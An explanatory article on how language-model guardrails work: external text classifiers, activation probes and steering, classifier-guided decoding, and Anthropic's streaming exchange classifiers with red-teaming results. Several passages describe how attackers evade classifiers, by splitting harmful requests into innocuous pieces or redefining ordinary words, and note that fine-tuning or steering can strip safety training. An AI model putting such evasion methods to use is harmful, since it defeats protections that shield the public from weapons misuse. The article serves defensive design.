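# Why external safety classifiers read text but cannot write activations, and what that means for guardrail design

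## How a language model produces an answer, and where a safeguard can attach

A guardrail is any system, around or inside a deployed language model, meant to prevent harmful answers. Many guardrails are external text classifiers, which are separate models that read the text going into or coming out of the protected model (the one that answers the user) and score how harmful it looks. Other guardrails work on the protected model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Some of these only measure the activations, while others change them as the model generates its answer, which changes the answer. An external text classifier can neither measure nor change the activations, because it runs as a separate program and receives only text.

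### From a prompt to the next token

Suppose a user types "How do I pick a lock?" Before the model runs, a small program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, and punctuation marks) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The question is about seven tokens long. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download, with a vocabulary of 201,088 entries. Some of these entries never occur in ordinary writing and only mark the boundaries between messages.

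The model uses each token's number to look up a row in a large table of learned numbers. That row is a vector, 2,880 numbers long in both gpt-oss models. From here until the end, the model handles only vectors, one for each token.

The vectors go through a stack of layers, 36 in the larger gpt-oss model and 24 in the smaller. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens in each. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens: at the position of "lock" it computes a weighted mixture of what stands at "How", "do", "I", "pick", "a" and "lock" itself, with weights that depend on the text. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Write h₀ for the vector a token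 starts with, and a₁ and f₁ for what the two blocks of the first layer contribute:

h₁ = h₀ + a₁ + f₁

h₂ = h₁ + a₂ + f₂

and so on up to h₃₆. This running sum is the residual stream. The picture goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) draws the strong conclusion that the stream is the only channel through which the model's components communicate across layers and positions. For someone building a safeguard this is convenient. If an early layer computes something about the request and a later layer uses it, the information has to pass through the stream, where an instrument can in principle measure it. And one extra term in the sum reaches every layer above.

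"Activations" means all these intermediate numbers, including the residual stream. Counting only the stream as it leaves each layer, seven tokens in the larger gpt-oss model give 7 × 36 × 2,880 = 725,760 numbers, which no person can interpret by looking at them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to translate activations into words. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions are sometimes wrong, and each takes hundreds of tokens to generate. A guardrail usually needs only a single number for how harmful the exchange looks.

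After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another learned table to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. One forward pass covers everything from the token vectors to these logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Since each logit comes from a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split it into the direct contributions of separate components. For the same reason, adding a vector at a middle layer can change how likely the answer is to open with instructions rather than an apology.

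The model appends the new token to the text and runs again to get the next one, until it draws a token that marks the end. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, divide this work into prefilling, which processes the prompt, and decoding, which produces the answer one token at a time. Between steps the model keeps a KV cache, which holds two vectors (a "key" and a "value") per layer for every earlier token, so that attention can reuse them instead of recomputing them. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, put the cache at roughly 320 KiB per token for a model with 70 billion parameters, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens.

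When prefilling ends, the model has processed the whole request but the user has not seen any of the answer, so a check at that point can still prevent the entire answer. A change to the activations at one token also affects later forward passes, because the layers above compute their keys and values from the changed activations, and every later token attends to those keys and values.

### Five places to attach a safeguard

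A safeguard can act on the prompt text, the activations, the next-token scores or the answer text. It can also act during training on the weights, which are the model's learned numbers.

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 27 published methods by where they intervene. The methods require quite different levels of access. One of them, Self-Reminder, adds a reminder about safe behaviour to the end of the user's query, which anyone who can send a prompt can do. Methods that work on activations or next-token scores require access to the running model, so an outsider can use them only on a model with downloadable weights.

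Safeguards that act on the scores get less attention than the others. *CARE* (2025) mentions contrastive decoding, which uses a second model's output to correct the scores at every step, and guided decoding, which uses a reward model (a model that rates text) to evaluate the candidate tokens. More familiar safeguards act on the finished answer, which software can filter or send back for a rewrite.

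Training can build a safeguard into the weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, lists training as a defence that shapes the model's own robustness. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the data for the gpt-oss models and later, in post-training, taught them to refuse a wide range of requests. Developers can also edit the weights directly. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identifies attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) that detect harmful content and a separate set that produce refusals, then scales the weights each set uses to write to the residual stream by a chosen factor.

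A safeguard trained into the weights needs no second system to run, but further training can weaken it unintentionally. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained three open models to prefer safe answers and then tried a known jailbreak (a prompt written to get past safeguards). The jailbreak produced harmful help in 2.7% of attempts. After they trained the same models further on an ordinary, harmless set of instructions, it succeeded in 43.6%.

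### Reading and writing, text and activations

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers. For a designer, the most important differences among safeguards that operate during this time are whether they read or write, and whether they act on text or activations.

| | Text | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| **Read** | External text classifier: scores the prompt, the answer or both | Probe: scores the numbers inside the protected model |
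| **Write** | Blocked or replaced text, or extra instructions in the prompt | Steering: changes the numbers during the answer |

For questions of access, next-token scores belong in the right-hand column because they exist only inside the running model, even though they concern a single word of text.

Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a page of advice for developers, describes a safeguard that reads text. A small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, screens what the user typed before the main model receives it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes one that also writes text. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the software can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, or in a narrow set of cases stop the answer altogether. The added instructions affect activations because they become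 tokens and then vectors, like any other text, but the operator cannot choose the change in the vectors this way.

A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum of activations, trained on labelled examples. Google has added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe needs little extra computation because the protected model has already done most of the computing. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes activations as intermediate results that a model normally uses once and discards. The drawback is that each probe is specific to one model. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) implements a fixed policy for a specific target model and requires access to that model's activations.

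Steering fills the remaining cell. In Activation Addition, one of the methods that Si and colleagues review, the operator compares the model's activations on contrasting prompts and uses the difference to push later answers in the wanted direction. This adds one more term to the sum above.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Both kinds of reader in the table are classifiers, which are programs that sort their inputs into classes, here harmful and harmless. A classifier usually returns a score, commonly between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags any input that scores above it.

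A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags, such as the lock question when it comes from someone shut out of their own house. A false negative is a harmful request that scores below the threshold and goes through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it misses. Papers often report the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones, so moving a given classifier's threshold to improve one error rate risks worsening the other.

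Because harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most of a detector's flags mistakes. In a hypothetical but not unrealistic case, a detector screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It misses 5% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 95 harmful requests and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so over 99% of its flags are mistakes. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would reduce the mistaken flags to about 500. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compare detectors mainly at low false positive rates in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, because performance at those rates determines whether a classifier is fit for production.

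Operators therefore tend to choose the threshold based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a month-long trial, their final system flagged 0.05% of requests in Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic. That figure includes correct flags, so it is not strictly a false positive rate. The system's first stage, a probe, had a much looser threshold and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. Operators can tolerate that many flags when each one only triggers another check.

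A threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate on one dataset may not do so on another. Guan and colleagues chose thresholds that should have given a false positive rate of 5%. On the test data, the rate was 19.0% for one of their probes and 5.6% for Qwen3Guard, an external text classifier. The probe also caught slightly more harm (98.6% against 96.8%), so it could seem the better detector to anyone who didn't also compare false positive rates.

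### Refusal, and acting on a flag

A model's refusal is an answer, generated the same way as any other. Training has shaped the weights so that, after certain prompts, the tokens that begin a refusal get high scores, and the software draws them as it would any others. An external block comes from outside the model, even if the user sees similar words. For example, when a safety classifier declines a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, the developer's program receives a "refusal" code as the reason the response stopped. Anthropic advises developers to treat that code as a verdict of "harmful".

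A guardrail has to detect harm and change behaviour. A detector only produces a score, so the guardrail also needs a way to act on that score, such as blocking or rewriting text, adding an instruction or changing the activations.

An experiment by Guan and colleagues shows how much depends on the response to an alarm. They took a 14-billion-parameter model that had become less safe after harmless further training, replayed its finished conversations through a larger model, and scored them with a probe on the larger model's activations. They then tried different responses to the probe's alarms. In the version with safety training in its weights, jailbreaks succeeded in 50.0% of attempts. Blocking flagged answers by replacing them with refusals cut this to 4.2%, and asking the model for a safe rewrite did equally well. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 10.8% to 12.4% with blocking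 and 12.0% with rewriting. In a second version, which relied on steering for its safety, blocking cut the jailbreak success rate from 63.9% to 5.6%. Steering the model more strongly after an alarm gave erratic results, and at some thresholds jailbreaks succeeded more often than before. Blocking also reduced the success rate when a text classifier replaced the probe.

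## Checking what access you have: why a separate classifier cannot write activations

Before choosing a safeguard, a designer needs to know which parts of the protected model the guardrail can reach. An external text classifier can usually reach only the text, for four reasons, some firmer than others. The connection carries only text and a verdict, a different company may run the protected model, the classifier often runs at the wrong time to change activations, and the classifier is a different network whose activations mean different things.

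### The connection, the operator and the timing

Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, exchanges only text with the system that calls it. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, each call puts the user's prompt, and optionally the answer, into a template that lists 14 hazard categories. The classifier then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Because this exchange carries no activations, a program connected this way cannot change the protected model's activations, however capable it is. This limit comes from how the connection was built, and an operator who controls both ends can build one that carries activations.

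Passing only text to the classifier also blocks the gradient from its score back to the activations. Within a single network, software can compute a gradient, which gives the effect that a small change in each internal number would have on the final score. An operator could use it to adjust the activations so that the classifier's harm score falls. But a gradient needs a smooth path from the activations to the score, and drawing a token breaks that path, because a tiny change in the activations either leaves the token as it was or swaps it for a different one. So even when both models run on the same machine, the verdict on a piece of text does not by itself show how to change the activations.

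Who runs the classifier and the model it guards depends more on contracts than on technology. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis timed a set of guardrail models, it hosted all of them itself except OpenAI's moderation model, which it measured through OpenAI's hosted service. A customer of such a service may use it to guard a model that a third company runs. OpenAI then has no access to the guarded model, and the customer has what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, meaning it can send queries and see outputs but cannot inspect weights, activations or intermediate computations. Better engineering of the classifier cannot provide the missing access. A company that runs both models does not face this obstacle. Anthropic points out that a prompt classifier processes the same input text as the model it guards, so the two can share computation.

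Timing is the weakest of the four reasons. If a classifier must approve a prompt before the protected model runs, it finishes before any activations exist, and if it screens finished answers, it starts after the last forward pass. But these are scheduling choices, and an operator who controls generation can also run a classifier between tokens.

### Why the numbers do not carry over

Even if one company runs both models and can pass any vector between them, the classifier's direction for "harmful" would not keep its meaning when added to the protected model's residual stream. The two models' vectors may not have the same number of coordinates, and even if they do, the coordinates have no shared meaning. A model with a residual stream of only two numbers is enough to show this.

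Say the stream holds h = (2, 1), and the next layer computes a refusal score from it with the weights w = (1, 3):

w · h = 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5

Now build a second model by turning every vector in the stream a quarter turn anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). The stream holds h′ = (−1, 2). Turning the weights in the same way gives w′ = (−3, 1), which undoes the rotation:

w′ · h′ = (−3) × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 5

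The two models compute the same score from every prompt, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. But adding the vector (1, 0) to each stream moves their refusal scores in opposite directions. The first model's stream becomes (3, 1) and its score rises to 6, while the second model's stream becomes (0, 2) and its score falls to 2. To raise the second model's score to 6 as well, the operator has to rotate the added vector to (0, 1).

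Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that the same thing works in full-size transformers, the type of network described above, for any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection, which leaves lengths unchanged). They write activations as rows, so that weights multiply from the right, and change the weights as follows:

- token table: W_embd becomes W_embd Q
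- weights that read from the stream: W_in becomes Qᵀ W_in
- weights that write to the stream: W_out becomes W_out Q
- final table that gives the logits: W_head becomes Qᵀ W_head

Since Q Qᵀ is the identity matrix, each block receives the same input as before. The change has to cover the whole network because the stream is a running sum, and adding a rotated term to an unrotated one would give a meaningless result. The network also rescales the stream between blocks, commonly with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length. Rotation does not change that length. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an arbitrary rotation does not preserve this step. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore first move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

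*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream do stand out in trained models. Anthropic's 2021 framework for transformer circuits had concluded, from the same reasoning, that no set of axes there is special. The 2023 paper tentatively attributes the difference to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the updates to each coordinate separately. This makes the axes less arbitrary within one model, but it gives no reason to think that the seventeenth coordinate of one model corresponds to the seventeenth of another.

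Separately trained models can differ even in the scale of their activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the average variance of a coordinate among texts of the same class is about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. The square roots of these figures show that a coordinate typically varies by about 0.1 in Llama and by 63 to 84 in Gemma, so a push sized for Llama would be negligible next to the normal variation in Gemma.

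The coordinate problem is therefore a firm objection to copying raw numbers. It is a weaker objection to translating them.

### PPLM: a classifier that writes activations

Classifiers have been used to write a language model's activations since at least 2019, when *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues) presented PPLM. This method uses a small classifier to push a generator's activations towards a chosen attribute, such as a topic, a positive tone or the absence of toxic language. The generator was GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. The classifier was a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute, trained on the generator's output vectors averaged over the text.

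For each new token, the software runs the generator forward, and the classifier estimates the probability that the text has the attribute *a*. The software then runs backward through both to find the gradient of that probability's logarithm with respect to the KV cache, H. It accumulates a change to the cache, ΔH, in small steps:

ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here α sets the step size and γ controls how far the software evens out large and small gradients. After 3 to 10 steps, the software runs the generator forward again with the shifted cache and samples the token. Sampling would normally stop the gradient, so when the classifier has to evaluate one token ahead, PPLM feeds in a weighted average of all possible tokens instead of a sampled one. Without a further constraint, this procedure soon produces text that scores well on the classifier but makes little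 sense, so Dathathri and colleagues add a penalty for moving too far from the unmodified model's predictions.

When PPLM used word lists to steer GPT-2, human raters found 46.9% of the passages on topic, compared with 11.1% for plain GPT-2. With a toxicity classifier, PPLM cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts that an attack algorithm had optimised to provoke them. The effect was less clear on three ordinary prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group, where the toxic share went from 10% to 6%, from 12% to 4%, and from 8% to 10%.

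PPLM needs nearly full access to the generator, because it uses the weights, the cache and a backward pass. Its classifier also reads the generator's vectors rather than text, so PPLM is closer to a probe that can also write activations than to an external text classifier. It is also slow. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) found that a larger GPT-2 took 3.116 seconds per token with PPLM and 0.060 seconds without it.

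### FUDGE and GeDi: a second model that changes next-token scores

An operator who cannot reach the hidden layers may still be able to reach the scores that come out of the last one. FUDGE, from Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, does this with a classifier that reads only text. At each step it takes the 200 tokens that the generator rates most likely, appends each in turn to the text so far, and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the wanted attribute. To learn this, the classifier trains on unfinished openings of labelled texts, each with the label of the whole. Bayes' rule then says how to combine the two models:

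P(next token | text so far, a) ∝ P(a | text so far + next token) × P(next token | text so far)

Suppose the generator gives "First" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the classifier puts the chance of a harmless answer at 0.1 after "First" and 0.9 after "Sorry". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.08 for "First" and 0.18 for "Sorry". When these are rescaled to add up to one, "Sorry" becomes the more likely opening, at 69%.

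FUDGE needs the generator's output scores, the ability to change them before each token is sampled, and a classifier that uses the same tokenizer as the generator. It does not need the generator's weights, and an operator can swap in any other generator that shares the tokenizer. Reading text was an advantage in one of Yang and Klein's tests, which asked for a second line to each of 154 Shakespeare couplets with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time and PPLM never did. Yang and Klein suspect that the generator's last hidden layer does not hold metre and rhyme in an easily usable form. Poetry is very different from harmful requests, but the result is a reason not to assume that access to activations always makes a classifier better.

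Scoring 200 continuations at every step is expensive if the classifier is large. GeDi, the method of Krause and colleagues, avoids this by using a second language model as the classifier. The smaller model (345 million parameters, guiding one of 1.5 billion) predicts the next token twice, once under a code for wanted text and once under a code for unwanted text. With both kinds equally likely beforehand, and leaving out a correction for length,

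P(wanted | text) = P(text | wanted) / [P(text | wanted) + P(text | unwanted)]

Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so two runs are enough to classify every possible next token. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, more than 30 times faster than PPLM. GeDi needs the same access as FUDGE, including the shared tokenizer. Its published code included a version that guided GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, so write access to the scores can be possible without hosting the model, depending on what the provider's interface returns and accepts.

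It is uncertain how well these methods work on newer models. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) reran GeDi on Llama 3.1 8B and asked for text of a given level of politeness. A judge model found the right level in 22.1% of GeDi's outputs, compared with 56.7% for a plain instruction in the prompt. Their own method, which needs no second model and raises the scores of tokens that a table associates with the wanted style, reached 77.2%. They used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions or refuse, so the comparison is weak evidence about refusal.

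FUDGE and GeDi affect the model's hidden activations only indirectly, when a token they helped to select becomes part of the context for the next step.

### Carrying an intervention from one model to another

In the two-number example, the operator could correct a misdirected push by rotating it, because the rotation was known. For two real models, nobody knows the corresponding map in advance, but software can estimate it. Sadeghi and Becker list Oozeer and colleagues (2025) among the researchers who have used learned maps to move steering vectors between models, both between different sizes in one family and between families.

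Sadeghi and Becker's own procedure shows what this involves. They ran pairs of models on the same 12,800 pieces of neutral text, recorded the activations of both, and fitted a linear map with an offset:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering vector is the difference between two activations, so the map's offset cancels, and multiplying model A's vector by M gives the vector to add in model B. A probe scores activations instead of shifting them, so Sadeghi and Becker fit a second map, from B back to A, and multiply the probe's weights by that map's transpose.

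Sadeghi and Becker tested this on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. A transferred steering vector kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. By the criteria they had fixed beforehand, nine of the 12 were inconclusive, and some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than neutral text. In their experiment closest to refusal, which pushed models towards answering "I don't know", the transferred vectors kept 30% to 79% of the effect on answers the model was unsure of. That range is wide for a guardrail, so an operator would have to measure how much of the effect is kept for a particular pair of models.

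*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also reports mixed results. Vectors that make a model respond in a given language transferred well for some languages but not others, and results were weaker for instructions about format. However, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds that the geometry of different models matches approximately up to a rotation, which would make the toy example above more realistic.

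The maps differ in the data they need. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fits its map on activations from both a small and a large model, to steer the large one with vectors from the small one. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses the tables that turn final vectors into logits, and steers an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from 1- and 3-billion-parameter models. *PRISM* (2026) fits its map on harmless inputs only, so the operator doesn't have to run harmful requests through the larger model while fitting it.

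These methods don't help someone who has only an API. Each one needs activations or weights from the receiving model to fit the map between the two models' coordinates, and then write access to that model's activations to apply the result.

### Changing activations by changing the text

An API customer can still change activations indirectly by adding text to the prompt. For example, a guardrail can add instructions after a classifier flags text. But the customer can only change activations in ways that text can produce.

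Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that prompting almost surely cannot reproduce the activations that steering creates. The intuition is that only finitely many prompts fit in any context window. With gpt-oss's vocabulary, for example, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁷ possible prompts of seven tokens. Each prompt gives one vector at a given layer and position, so prompts can produce only isolated points in the continuous space of possible vectors. For a prompt to reproduce a steered activation, adding the steering vector to one of these points would have to give exactly another.

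Operators usually compute steering vectors from the model's own activations on two contrasting sets of prompts rather than choosing them at random, so counting alone is not enough. The proof covers these computed vectors. It also covers a vector designed to produce a match at one particular token, in which case the two runs almost surely differ at the next token.

The theorem concerns only exact matches, and different activations can lead to the same answer. A user who asks a model to decline the next question will probably get a refusal very similar to a steered one, even if the activations differ. Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three models, both by working backwards from the activations to tokens and by putting many examples before the prompt. The distances between the prompted and steered activations stayed large, but there are many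 other ways to search, so how close a prompt can get remains an open question.

Prompting sometimes works better than steering activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a kind of steering and finds that popular steering methods do not imitate it faithfully. Steering improved when its strength varied from token to token, but prompting still did better on a test with complex instructions. However, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that prompting for a behaviour does not guarantee it.

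### What each role can read and write

The terms for levels of access are not fully settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for access that includes some of a model's internals, such as hidden activations or token probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same term for the access of a company that deploys someone else's model and has its logs and system prompts but none of its internals. A probe may be possible under the first definition but is impossible under the second. Asking a provider which quantities its interface returns and which ones customers can change is safer than relying on the term.

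Providers have reasons to limit what they return to users. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its vectors. They also describe interfaces that would let outside evaluators use some internal tools without receiving the weights, so evaluators could have access to activations without having the model itself. The table below shows the access each role usually has.

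| Role | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| API customer | Prompts and answers; next-token scores if the provider returns them | Prompts, system prompts and the version of the answer that its own users see; next-token scores if the provider accepts adjustments |
| Host of an open-weight model | All text, scores, activations and weights | All of these, including the weights through further training |
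| Model developer | Everything the host can read, plus the training data and earlier versions of the weights | Everything the host can write, plus the original training, but not copies of the weights that others have already downloaded |

A company that rents an open-weight model from a hosting service belongs in the first row unless the service gives it more access. The weights are public, but the copy that answers the company's users runs on the service's machines. To use a probe or steering, the company would have to host the model itself or persuade the service to run the probe or apply the steering.

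Whoever holds the weights can also remove either kind of safeguard. They can stop calling an external classifier or leave out the code that reads and changes activations, and Mishra and colleagues point out that steering can itself override a model's safety training. Both kinds of safeguard therefore restrain users only if whoever runs the model cooperates.

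## Building a classifier that reads text

An operator who has access only to the text of a model's conversations can still build a strong guardrail. The main choices are what the classifier reads, when it reads it, how large it is, what examples it is trained on, and what score makes the system act. Anthropic described its choices in papers from January 2025 and January 2026, and several of those choices changed between the two.

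### Prompt, answer or whole exchange

An input classifier reads only the prompt, so it can stop a request before the protected model starts on it. But it has to score the request before there is an answer, and the model might have refused anyway. An output classifier reads only the answer, so it scores what the user would receive, however the user phrased the request.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used both an input and an output classifier. To find out what each added, they replayed a sample of prompts from a red-teaming exercise in which outsiders had tried to break an early version of the system for money. A model without safety training gave a harmful amount of detail in about 16% of cases. This figure is low, probably because the red-teamers had heavily altered their questions to get them past the classifiers. Ordinary safety training reduced the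 rate only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

This design is weak because neither classifier reads the whole exchange. A user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces spread over a long prompt, and the model combines them only when it answers. A user can also give ordinary words another meaning in the prompt, and the output classifier can then let a harmful answer through because the text looks harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers exploited both weaknesses.

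Such attacks usually make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues find the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the exchange as the answer grows. It needed no special training, because their existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges.

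To compare the designs, Anthropic paid red-teamers to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company is mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues illustrate why with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a technical process. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model shows how much more an attacker gains from a method that works every time, but it doesn't estimate real risk, because steps vary in difficulty and attackers can try again.

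Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against an exchange classifier, about half the rate per query. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute because it checked answers with a larger model than the old output classifier used.

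These counts are too small to show which design is harder to break. If the two were equally easy to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 226-in-921 chance of turning up in the exchange classifier's share of the queries, and two or fewer would have turned up there about a quarter of the time. The classifiers also guarded different models. Development times provide some further evidence. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the red-teamers' own estimates, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. But the best argument for an exchange classifier is that understanding a disguised answer requires the prompt, which an output classifier never receives.

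### Before, during or after the answer

A check that must finish before the model starts delays the first word of every answer, even harmless ones. A check on the finished answer has the most evidence, but either the user waits for the whole answer or the software shows it and then withdraws it if the check fails. Anthropic's classifiers therefore also run during generation, so the software can stop an answer partway through.

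This changes what the classifier has to learn. People or models label whole answers as harmful or harmless, while a streaming classifier has to give a score after every token. Sharma and colleagues add a small learned layer to their output classifier that produces a score sₜ between 0 and 1 at each token t. The classifier then learns to predict the label of the complete answer, y, from the part it has read so far, by minimising

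L = λ L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log pₜ if the full answer is harmful and −log(1 − pₜ) if it is harmless, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. L_next is the standard next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ. It discourages the classifier from overfitting to the labels.

The obvious choice for pₜ is the score itself, but that does not match how the software uses it. Suppose three successive tokens score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. The software stops the answer at the second token, so the lower score at the third makes no difference. The highest score so far (0.2, 0.7, 0.7) describes this better. Training on it is unstable, however, because only the highest-scoring token contributes to the gradient. Sharma and colleagues start with the plain scores and gradually move to the running maximum:

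pₜ = (1 − ω) sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

A streaming classifier is useful only if the software stops the answer when the classifier flags it. During the first red-teaming exercise, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. An operator should therefore test the whole deployed system as well as the classifier's scores.

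### How large a model

Larger classifiers are generally more accurate, all else being equal. Sharma and colleagues used the same data to train classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, and the larger ones caught more attacks at a fixed false positive rate. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks.

Across different model families, size is a poor guide to how well a model classifies text. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) prompted a range of models, without training them for the task, to rate how likely an action was to break a safety policy. One test used AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks for AI agents. Ray measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful task scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 0.58, while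 Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion reached 0.69.

Training for the task can matter more than size. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and compared them with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a classifier in three ways, one with 32 worked examples. The Haiku classifiers resisted more attacks, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less, but they still added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model.

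A cascade reduces that compute by screening everything with a lightweight detector and passing only suspicious cases to one that needs more compute. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two exchange classifiers, the first about a third of the size of the second. They set the first one's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier for a decision. Because the first classifier ran on all traffic, it accounted for about 77% of the total compute.

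The cascade cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software rather than from having two stages. These changes made the second classifier three times cheaper by itself. Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. No attack in the paid programme got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with a lot of effort and automated tools.

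### What to train it on

A classifier needs many examples of harmful exchanges and of harmless exchanges that resemble them. Sharma and colleagues generated most of their examples from a constitution, here a written list of rules about what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the constitution lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

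First, a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then makes varied copies of the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt or applying known types of jailbreak. A third model generates new attacks. Finally, the researchers add harmless exchanges that contractors collected, so that the classifier also learns what ordinary use looks like.

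In Sharma and colleagues' tests, classifiers performed better with more training data and generally with more varied copies. The rules describing harmless content matter as much as those describing harmful content, because a classifier that has only learned that chemistry can be dangerous will flag chemistry homework. Written rules also make the classifier easier to update, because when a new danger appears, the operator can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain without waiting for real cases to accumulate.

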